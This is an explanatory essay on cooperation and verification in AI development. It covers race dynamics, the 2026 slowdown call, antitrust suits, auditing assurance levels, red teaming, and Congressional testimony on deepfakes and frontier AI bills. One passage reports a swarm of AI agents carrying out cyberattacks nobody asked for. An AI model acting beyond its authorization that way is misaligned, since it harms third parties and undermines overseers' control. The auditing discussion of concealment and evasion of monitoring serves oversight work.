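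Even after the payoffs change, two developers who expect each other to rush will both rush. But real developers compete repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose they play the original game many times, and each stays careful until the other rushes, then always rushes. A developer who rushes now gains 1 in this round and loses 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *δ*, the expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so a developer does at least as well by staying careful if *δ* is at least 1/2.

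Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round, because a developer far enough ahead would not have to fear retaliation. They also say their model is too simple, because care comes in degrees, companies can be careless without meaning to, and companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

### What the policy team proposed

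Askell and colleagues suggest four strategies:

1. Correct mistaken beliefs, for instance that AI companies can safely ignore the risks, or that rivals' interests conflict more than they really do.
2. Work together on shared research problems, such as common tests, methods for verifying what a system will do, and defences against synthetic media.
3. Give outsiders more insight into AI development, preferably in small steps that rivals can match, so that nobody risks much at once.
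4. Reward high safety standards and penalise low ones, through public praise and criticism, money, law, or early access to new computing hardware.

They mention GPT-2 and Grover as experiments that might make research collaboration less risky. OpenAI had already gone much further in its Charter by promising to help a careful rival that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

Correcting beliefs and being more open mostly increase trust, which isn't enough if rushing alone is still the most profitable choice. Joint research can make safety cheaper, but penalties are the most direct way to make rushing unprofitable, and companies have limited power to punish one another. The examples of self-regulation given by Askell and colleagues support this. They report that the nuclear industry's inspectorate is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the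 chemical industry, and suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions. If they are right, AI companies probably need a government to back up any agreement that is expensive to keep.

### The call for a slowdown in 2026

This was mostly theory for seven years. Then, on 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading AI companies said publicly that development should slow down. The first was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which he, Clark and other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz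 (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours.

Amodei's reasons are a good example of Shared Downside. He was alarmed that AI systems were helping to build their successors and that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He wrote that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. The companies had a political reason too, since members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

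Many people suspected that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. When AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, the administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

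The game gives no grounds for dismissing this suspicion, because price-fixing has the same payoffs. Two shops that both charge high prices might earn 3 each, while one that undercuts the other earns 4. Anything that helps developers stick to an agreement on safety could also help a cartel stick to its prices. Whether an agreement is good for the public depends on how it affects people outside the game.

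Askell and colleagues were aware of this. They describe a price war as a collective action problem that companies would like to solve but consumers would not want solved, and they define cooperation as keeping up spending on safety while competing on everything else. That reply works well for measures like a common safety test, which a new company can also pass if it isn't too expensive. It is less convincing for a slowdown, which directly limits how fast products improve and could preserve the leaders' positions. But a self-interested proposal can still reduce a real danger, so Karpf's point is a better reason to have someone other than Anthropic set the pace than to reject a slower pace.

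### What antitrust law allows

Askell and colleagues say only that joint research should comply with antitrust law. In *AI & antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers and concluded that several could break the European Union's ban on agreements that restrict competition. Lawfare describes a similar fear among American developers and quotes Anthropic asking for more clarity about how laboratories may work together on safety standards.

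The fear was reasonable. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

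Askell and colleagues on the policy team recommend that companies declare their intentions openly so that rivals will trust them, but the plaintiffs are using such declarations as evidence of an agreement.

The law still leaves developers some room. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI and said it didn't need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. A government can also require all companies to be careful, so that they don't need an agreement. Lawyers disagree about how much companies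 may do together without such a requirement. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can recognise genuine safety cooperation or whether the agencies should issue clearer guidance.

### States and open-source groups

A game with two companies also leaves out many of the organisations that can build a strong model. Suppose a developer needs to be at least 2/3 sure that nobody will rush, and that one hasty rival does as much damage to it as several. With three rivals who decide independently, it has to be about 87% sure of each, because

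$$0.87^3\approx\tfrac{2}{3}$$

A developer with ten rivals has to be 96% sure that each one will be careful. A few American companies might trust each other that much, but they are unlikely to trust every government and every group that publishes its models.

On the other hand, a rival that is far behind does less harm by rushing. Askell and colleagues expected the problem to be worst when the leaders are close together, and Amodei applies similar reasoning to China. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise overtake them. With a six-month lead, American companies could slow down by at most six months in total, unless China slowed down too. OpenAI's 2019 summary leaves cooperation between states to later work. So far the two governments have fallen short of Amodei's third step,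 though he mentions that the White House has moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Groups that publish weights are difficult to include for another reason. Some of them don't sell their models, so they have no customers to lose, and they can't undo a release. But they need computing power. Connor Leahy and the Brown University students both copied GPT-2 on hardware that Google lent them for free, and Google could have attached conditions to the loan. Askell and colleagues similarly list early access to new computing hardware as a possible reward. Offering hardware becomes less effective as training gets cheaper.

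### What rivals have actually done together

Rival developers have cooperated most readily when it required little sacrifice. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. Publishing a result that favours a competitor is a sign of good faith, but the models were already available to the public, so neither company had to delay a product.

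In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The next month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on AI safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the accord in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments. Such commitments can increase trust, but they do little to reduce what a company gains by breaking them.

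Anthropic has also tried to make being careful alone more rewarding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In the game this is Low Exposure, because a developer that is careful first gets better staff in return. The only evidence for how well it works is Amodei's account of his own company. By November he was asking for legislation to govern the pace of AI, which suggests he doesn't expect recruitment to be enough.

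All this is what we would expect if Askell and colleagues are right, but it is a weak test of their theory. Nobody has measured the payoffs, and companies predictably prefer cheap promises to expensive ones. A better test would be whether two close rivals both delay finished models when doing so costs them significant sales. The September declarations could lead to that, but Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Until they do, none of them can tell whether another has broken the agreement.

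The closest parallel to GPT-2 came on 5 December 2026, when the two companies announced in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that each had, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both will move their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses by the middle of 2027, instead of several years later.

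In 2019 OpenAI largely didn't know what its rivals had built or whether they would publish it. This time two close competitors had similar dangerous knowledge, and both kept the details private. But this was an unusually easy case. A company that published an attack would get some scientific credit but endanger its own systems and customers, so Low Advantage and Shared Downside both apply strongly. The companies also consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that officials and the two laboratories coordinated to calm fears about encryption. The companies mention no binding agreement with each other, so they may have reached the same decision separately, under the same pressure.

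Their silence also can't stop others from finding the weaknesses. They write that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they are still looking for such flaws themselves. As with GPT-2, withholding only gives defenders time, but defenders can use it better than they could in 2019 because they already have new cryptographic standards to switch to. Nobody had a comparable remedy for convincing fake text.

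## Can outsiders check what a developer says about safety?

An agreement between developers is hard to sustain if none of them can tell whether the others are keeping it, and the public has similar difficulty checking what any one developer says. In February 2019 OpenAI estimated that the full GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects. Anyone with the weights could have measured this rate to within about five percentage points by generating 400 samples and asking independent readers to judge them. But OpenAI withheld the weights at the time, so almost no one outside the company could run such a test.

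The policy team published a general answer to this problem in April 2020. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes ten mechanisms, or ways of producing evidence about how a developer behaves.

### What makes a claim verifiable

The work began with a 35-person workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, two months after the GPT-2 announcement. The finished report has 59 authors from 30 institutions. Ten of the authors worked at OpenAI, including Clark, Askell and Krueger. Specialists drafted the parts on their own fields, and not every author endorsed everything in it. The group had meant to write about trust in AI generally, but narrowed the subject when reviewers' comments showed how much of it lay outside the authors' expertise.

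By then, more than 80 organisations had published principles for AI, including OpenAI in its Charter, but outsiders could rarely tell whether anyone was following them. Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be false and if people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. "We will act in the interests of society" is too vague to check. A promise to assess the risks of publishing a model together with qualified outsiders is much easier to check, because people can look for evidence that the outsiders took part.

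They borrow a method for laying out such judgments from safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power, who separate the claim, the evidence and the argument connecting them. This makes it easier to notice when the evidence is sound but the argument is weak.

### Institutions

Developers have good reasons to keep some data and trade secrets private, but secrecy also protects them from scrutiny. In a third-party audit, an independent expert sees the private material, checks the developer's claims against it and can publish the conclusion. Financial auditors work like this. In 2020 there were no established methods for auditing AI, and it was unclear who would pay, so Brundage and colleagues recommended only that a task force study the options. One possibility was a "regulatory market", in which a government decides what level of safety it wants and private bodies compete to design the detailed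 oversight.

Developers also fail to foresee how their systems can go wrong. Red teams, which the *Malicious Use* report had discussed, may find these problems more easily if their members didn't build the system. In 2020 few AI developers had the expertise for red teaming. Companies could share a red team to spread the cost, but if its members all search in the same way, they will miss the same flaws and everyone will overestimate how safe the systems are. A red team is also weak evidence of safety unless outsiders know that it is good at finding flaws.

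Outsiders who find a flaw have little reason to tell the developer. Software companies deal with this by paying bug bounties, and the report proposes similar rewards for finding bias and safety problems in AI systems. Unlike most software bugs, though, bias in a model may have no quick fix. A badly designed bounty can also draw people to the wrong problems. Few people may take part, in which case finding no flaws would be only weak evidence that none exist.

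The last institutional mechanism is sharing reports of incidents, meaning cases where a system caused harm or nearly did. A company that reports its own failures bears all the embarrassment, while its competitors get most of the benefit. The proposed remedy is a neutral body that collects reports under a confidentiality agreement and removes the companies' names. The Partnership on AI had already started a public database from press reports and similar sources, but outsiders can't tell from a database whether a company has reported everything.

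### Software

After an accident, investigators need to know how a system was built, tested and used. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, but AI developers had no comparable standard for audit trails. Brundage and colleagues wanted standards bodies to specify what developers of safety-critical systems must record. Such a standard has to balance completeness against efficiency, and the records have to be hard to tamper with.

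Even a complete log won't show why a neural network gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying the network's internal workings. A useful explanation has to make sense to the person asking and accurately describe what the model did. Its accuracy is difficult to confirm because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. A clear but false explanation could lead people to trust a system more than they should.

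The third software mechanism, privacy-preserving machine learning, is for claims about personal data. In federated learning, the data stay on people's own devices, and only updates to the model leave them. In encrypted computation, the model works on data that its operator can't read. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide each person's contribution. The report illustrates the idea with a survey in which everyone tosses a coin, half of them answer honestly, and the other half toss again and let the second coin answer for them. If *t* is the true share of people for whom the answer is yes, the share who say yes is

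$$y=\frac{t}{2}+\frac{1}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=2y-\frac{1}{2}$$

If 40% say yes, the true figure is about 30%, but nobody can tell whether any particular yes was honest. Each technique protects against only some threats. Federated learning alone, for instance, doesn't stop a model from memorising personal details. Encryption also makes the computing slower. In 2020, mainly large technology companies had the skills to use these methods.

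### Hardware

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects data and programs even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. iPhones keep face-recognition data in one. A chip can also sign a statement about the software it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check it. In one test on an ordinary processor, a pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside, and the final accuracy was 90.8% inside and 92.4% outside. These losses in speed and accuracy are small, but the largest models need specialised chips, and secure enclaves were not available for those in 2020. Researchers have also broken the security of some enclaves.

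Measuring computing power precisely would help auditors notice undeclared work. If a company has far more computing power than its declared projects need, an auditor can ask how it uses the rest. But developers had no standard way to measure it. This is difficult because an 8-bit calculation needs less hardware than a 64-bit one, and many projects start from existing models. Brundage and colleagues asked for one laboratory to account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project, as a trial.

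The report's final mechanism is public funding of computing power for academics, who otherwise can't rebuild or thoroughly test the largest models. A Google programme had supplied the hardware for copies of GPT-2, but companies may cut such programmes when business is bad, so the report proposes that governments pay instead. This could be expensive, however, and buying from one supplier would leave researchers dependent on it.

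### Testing one of OpenAI's claims

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it wrote, "We've seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". This described what OpenAI had seen, but most readers wanted to know whether anyone was misusing the model. To infer that from OpenAI's statement, they needed reason to think that misuse would have left traces where OpenAI was looking.

If OpenAI had kept records of which forums it watched, when, and what it found, an auditor could have checked the literal claim fairly easily by reading them. The auditor would also have had to ask which findings OpenAI had dismissed as weak, because OpenAI didn't define "strong" in the post.

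Incident sharing would have been more useful for finding out whether people were misusing GPT-2. Email providers and social media companies handled spam and fake accounts that OpenAI couldn't see, and a neutral body could have collected suspicious cases from them. But a lack of reports would have meant little unless the companies could recognise GPT-2's text, and the detectors of the time were unreliable.

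Red teaming could have helped in a less obvious way, by testing the search itself. Testers could have posted harmless imitation plans for misuse on the kinds of forum OpenAI monitored, and an auditor could have counted how many it noticed. Let *d* be the probability that OpenAI would detect misuse if there were any, and *m* the probability, before the search, that misuse was happening. If OpenAI finds nothing, the probability of misuse is

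$$\frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d)+(1-m)}$$

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of misuse. If OpenAI would catch 80% of cases, its silence should lower that estimate to 17%. If it would catch only 10%, which is quite possible for state-backed groups, its silence should lower the estimate only to 47%. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, but did not estimate how many it would miss.

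Most of the other mechanisms would not have helped. GPT-2 ran on its users' own computers, so OpenAI had no logs of what they did with it, and interpretability can't reveal who is running a model. Secure hardware might have shown that the weights OpenAI was withholding had stayed on its machines, but that is a different claim. Brundage and colleagues warn in their conclusion that narrow claims are easier to verify than the broad ones people usually care about. GPT-2 is an example, because the mechanisms work well for checking whether OpenAI saw any misuse but much less well for checking whether any occurred.

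### AVERI and the state of auditing in 2026

Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) the following year. Fortune (2026) reported its public launch on 15 January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a think tank that aims to make outside audits of the most advanced AI developers effective and universal, and traces the idea partly to the 2020 report. AVERI plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a large auditing firm. Its staff helped write AEF-1, a first standard for AI evaluators, which Brundage rates as "bronze". Sean McGregor, a member of the staff, also published BenchRisk, a method for judging the quality of the tests developers run on their models.

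*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AVERI's main publication so far, came out with the launch and surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. Contracts were usually confidential, and each assessment covered a single point in time, while companies kept changing their systems. Some of OpenAI's partners had better access in 2019, when they received the GPT-2 model itself.

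There had been progress as well. Government institutes in Britain and the United States had found problems that developers fixed before release. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, and outsiders had reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at the lowest of four levels of assurance that they define:

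| Level | Length | Rough cost | What an audit could detect | What it could miss | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| 2. Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
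| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

The paper calls these costs loose estimates, and its last two dates were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. It recommends the first level for advanced AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading companies. The fourth level is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

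The paper also explains how an accurate audit can mislead people. An auditor may correctly find that a company's main product is safe, even though a more dangerous internal model has weaker safeguards or the weights are easy to steal. AVERI therefore wants auditors to examine whole companies. Findings can also go out of date within days. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. AVERI proposes monitoring the systems continuously and automatically withdrawing a finding once its assumptions no longer hold.

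The 2020 hardware proposals have advanced less than auditing. Specialised AI chips with secure enclaves now exist, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have used NVIDIA's H100 to test a setup that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Accounting for computing power is still technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take companies' figures on trust. Incident sharing is further along, at least for public cases. Brundage and colleagues checked their list of risks against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database.

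### Audits that a company can refuse

If audits are voluntary, the company can influence what the auditor sees, when the audit takes place and what the auditor publishes. Evaluators need the company's goodwill to get access and sometimes depend on it for money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies have selected. Brundage and colleagues cite the frauds at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when financial auditors get most of their income from a few large clients.

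AVERI itself has some ties to AI companies. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of those companies. According to Brundage, these donors are not executives, and no single donor provides most of the money. Anthropic, OpenAI and three other developers have also offered AVERI free use of their models. These ties are much weaker than an auditor's fee, but an institute that judges audits should expect questions about them.

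One answer to the objection is that customers and insurers can demand audits even if the law doesn't. Some insurers already refuse to cover harm from AI, and an audit could give them the information they need to set a price. Product testing developed this way in other industries, where manufacturers pay for certificates because buyers avoid goods without them. I expect this to work better with large corporate customers than with the public. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that consumers often use products that conflict with their stated values, because convenience matters more to them.

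Another answer is to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. AVERI's paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From the third level upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about whatever it withheld. The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, like the body the United States created for financial auditing after Enron. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to handle both accreditation and funding. These measures would address the conflict of interest directly, but where audits are voluntary, a company could still refuse one on these terms.

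Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. California is setting up a register of AI auditors and will bar unregistered auditors from offering audits. Legal requirements stop companies from avoiding audits, but they don't make auditors independent if the companies still choose and pay them.

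The largest voluntary commitment so far is an addition to the White House accord of September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They have set no date for the auditors to finish. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) had already asked in November who would audit the auditors under the accord. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in the answer.

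Outsiders will easily be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor. To judge the audits, they would need to know who chose the auditor, how much the auditor may see and whether the company can block publication. OpenAI published the template for its GPT-2 partnerships in 2019, but few of today's evaluation contracts are public.

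## What OpenAI asked of Congress in 2019

Auditors can examine only what a company shows them. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, asked Congress to have the US government employ people who could measure AI for themselves. He made this request at three hearings, one in April 2018 and two in June 2019. GPT-2 came up most directly on 13 June 2019, at the House intelligence committee's hearing on deepfakes.

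### The hearing on deepfakes

In May 2019 somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, so that she seemed drunk. The altered video got millions of views within 48 hours. YouTube deleted it, while Facebook labelled it false and slowed its spread. The Register (2019) stressed that nobody had used machine learning to make it, but Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, saw it as a preview of how quickly a convincing fake could spread.

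The House Intelligence Committee's transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), records a discussion mostly about video and sound. Schiff brought up text in his opening remarks, when he imagined a troll farm using a program to write false news stories in bulk. Clark did not name GPT-2. He said only that OpenAI had been thinking about different ways to release its technology, and that this was hard because "science runs on openness".

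Clark devotes a section of his written statement to GPT-2, describing the staged release and the partnerships. He admits that OpenAI was "somewhat uncertain as to the threat" and says it did not know how to weigh the threat against the model's usefulness to scientists.

Clark's main point was that anyone could get the technology. While preparing his statement, he looked online and found free programs for making deepfakes, some of which ran in a web browser. A desktop computer with a good graphics card was enough. The same techniques also help researchers analyse health data and build speech translators, so he thought it would be difficult to restrict them without delaying other research. He suggested that it is sometimes easier to protect something else, for instance by making phone numbers harder to fake, which would hinder scammers who use synthetic voices.

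The other witnesses disagreed with him and with each other about what to do. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, wanted to change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so that it covered only platforms with reasonable moderation practices. She also thought platforms should have taken the Pelosi video down. Representative Jim Himes called that one of the scarier things he had heard that morning, because he worried about satire.

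Clark doubted that the law could control speech in this way, since people would quickly set up new platforms to get around the rules. He preferred to authenticate content and users, and to hold users responsible for some of what they posted. Clint Watts, a researcher on influence operations, didn't want platforms to remove every fake either. He wanted human reviewers to check posts that suddenly spread fast, and he recommended sanctions and cyber operations against foreign propagandists.

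The fourth witness, David Doermann, had started a programme for detecting manipulated media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Representative Chris Stewart asked him whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open source, a question similar to the one researchers had been arguing about since February. Doermann said his programme had deliberately published its work on detection, which uses the same technology as deepfakes. He said adversaries would learn it anyway and the public needed the tools. OpenAI's critics had said much the same about GPT-2. Clark didn't respond, and the committee moved on without hearing the case for withholding a model.

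### What Clark proposed

Clark's written and spoken statements contain these proposals:

| Addressed to | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Platforms | Confirm when a picture or video came unaltered from a phone, and label content of unclear origin "information provenance unknown" |
| Platforms and makers of editing software | Keep a log of edits to each image or video |
| Platforms and news organisations | Train large generators and detectors and share them privately; exchange warnings about fakes, as companies do about cyberattacks |
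| Researchers | Find out whether detectors can stay ahead of generators in the long run; combine detectors with other signals, such as signs that an account is a bot |
| Researchers | Study how fields such as gene editing deal with misuse, and develop norms for releasing AI |
| Government | Work with universities and companies on standard measures of how good fakes and detectors are; hire people who can track AI progress |
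| Government | Fund detection research over the long term, and hold competitions for new tools |
| Government | Teach children and adults about AI, as Finland does with a free online course |

The labels are meant to solve a problem that Citron and her co-author Bobby Chesney call the "liar's dividend." Once people know about deepfakes, someone caught on a genuine recording can say it is fake, so public education can make the problem worse. This also complicates Hugh Zhang's comparison of GPT-2 with Photoshop, which assumed that deceptive technology loses most of its power when everyone knows about it. Clark thought people would have to learn to distrust digital media by default, unless it came with some sign of authenticity.

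But a phone can authenticate only what its camera or microphone recorded. Text has no original recording, and someone can type or paste in GPT-2's output. Clark's most specific proposals to platforms would therefore have done little about the kind of synthetic media OpenAI had developed.

### From norms to measurement

In his April 2018 testimony, Clark had put professional norms first, followed by the workforce and then measurement. He pointed out that Berkeley had admitted 13 people from 474 applications for doctoral places in AI in 2011, and 46 from 2,229 in 2018. He asked for retraining programmes and more funded doctorates. For measurement, he suggested putting one agency in charge, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for the government before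 it closed in 1995.

In his spoken remarks of 13 June 2019, he listed norms fourth out of five, after detection tools, funding and measurement. His view of regulation had also changed a little since 2018, when he hoped that norms would spare Congress from "reactive regulation" and might later serve as templates for law. By 2019 he suspected that large-scale regulation would eventually be needed, but he wanted better information first.

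Clark also misjudged the harm from deepfakes in his 2018 testimony. He mentioned that people were using them to put celebrities' faces into pornographic films, but said there was "no indication anyone was harmed as a direct consequence". He worried about what the technology might do in politics. Citron told the 2019 hearing about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who had published an article in April 2018. People then circulated a fake sex video of her, along with her home address and threats of rape. She stopped working and stayed offline for months.

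On 26 June 2019 Clark appeared before the House Science Committee alongside Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University. This time he talked about AI in general. In his written statement, he asked for the equivalent of a "publicly funded weather forecasting" service for AI. He wanted the government to keep testing for bias in systems already on sale, possibly with a set of tests from NIST. He also wanted federal agencies to be more open about the AI they buy.

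In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI had asked governments to track the abilities of AI systems and their effects on society. Clark's testimony on 13 June was mostly about abilities, and his testimony on 26 June added more about effects. Together they made the announcement's one-sentence request specific enough for officials to act on, though Clark gave no budget and did not say which findings should lead to new rules.

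### What became of the proposals

Congress soon acted on some of these ideas. The defence act of December 2019 ordered a prize competition for detecting deepfakes and a report on how foreign governments might use them. A year later, the IOGAN Act directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media, and NIST to support work on measurements and standards. In 2023 the government set up an AI safety institute within NIST, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests advanced models and is the closest thing to the measuring agency Clark wanted. The 2026 defence act also has provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

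Adobe, Microsoft and others took up the idea of an edit log. In 2021 they founded C2PA, a coalition to develop a standard for attaching a record of origin and edits to a file. The standard works only if the software that handles the file supports it and keeps the record.

Clark can't take much of the credit for this, because Doermann and Watts asked for some of the same things at the hearing, and he noted that his list overlapped with one from the human rights organisation Witness. Still, his proposals were practical enough that Congress and companies adopted several within a few years.

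### The law on deepfakes

The main federal law on deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president signed on 19 May 2025, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). The law makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a crime and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It covers deepfakes as well as real pictures, according to Federal Trade Commission advice to victims reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). In May 2026 the commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reports.

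The act would cover the video of Ayyub if it appeared on an American platform today, but not the Pelosi video, and it doesn't apply to text. It is much closer to what Citron wanted than to anything Clark proposed, since it puts a legal duty on platforms. Clark's objection that new sites would spring up is still partly valid, but the government can act against those sites too. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized several that published fake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

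Congress is considering broader rules. The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right over AI copies of their voice and likeness, and Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, which appears to cover the same bill, reports that some senators were concerned about free speech. Another bill would ban digital impersonation with intent to defraud. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced.

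Minnesota has gone further and banned "nudification" technology itself. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), writing for the blog Techdirt, condemns the apps but thinks the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. If the courts agree, the case will support Clark's warning that it is hard to ban a harmful use of AI by restricting the tool.

### The frontier AI bills of December 2026

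*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would go well beyond what OpenAI asked for in 2019. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference |
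|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for some harm, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

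The FRONTIER Act is the closest to Clark's testimony, especially in its first version. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* says that version required independent audits and transparency reports. The next version gives the government power to act on evaluators' findings, which Clark did not request in 2019.

Schiff, who chaired the deepfake hearing and is now a senator, introduced the MONITOR Act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argues that Congress left technology companies to regulate themselves and failed on both social media and foreign interference online. He wants the law to require independent monitors inside AI companies.

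These bills would still need the kind of expertise Clark asked for, because a regulator that can't measure a model has no good basis for blocking it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another proposed framework, points out that the strength of a testing requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model.

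### Whether measurement was a convenient thing to ask for

A developer has a reason to prefer measurement to limits, because it can keep building and releasing models while officials collect data. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and its allies similarly argued in a letter to the Senate that companies' voluntary transparency would continue to fall short without binding federal standards. They wrote that the government should set those standards instead of the companies.

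In a footnote to his testimony of 26 June, Clark wrote that he could be blunt because OpenAI sold no commercial products and had no business that regulation could hurt. He was right about the products, but OpenAI had already set up its for-profit company and would soon have a business to protect. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in July.

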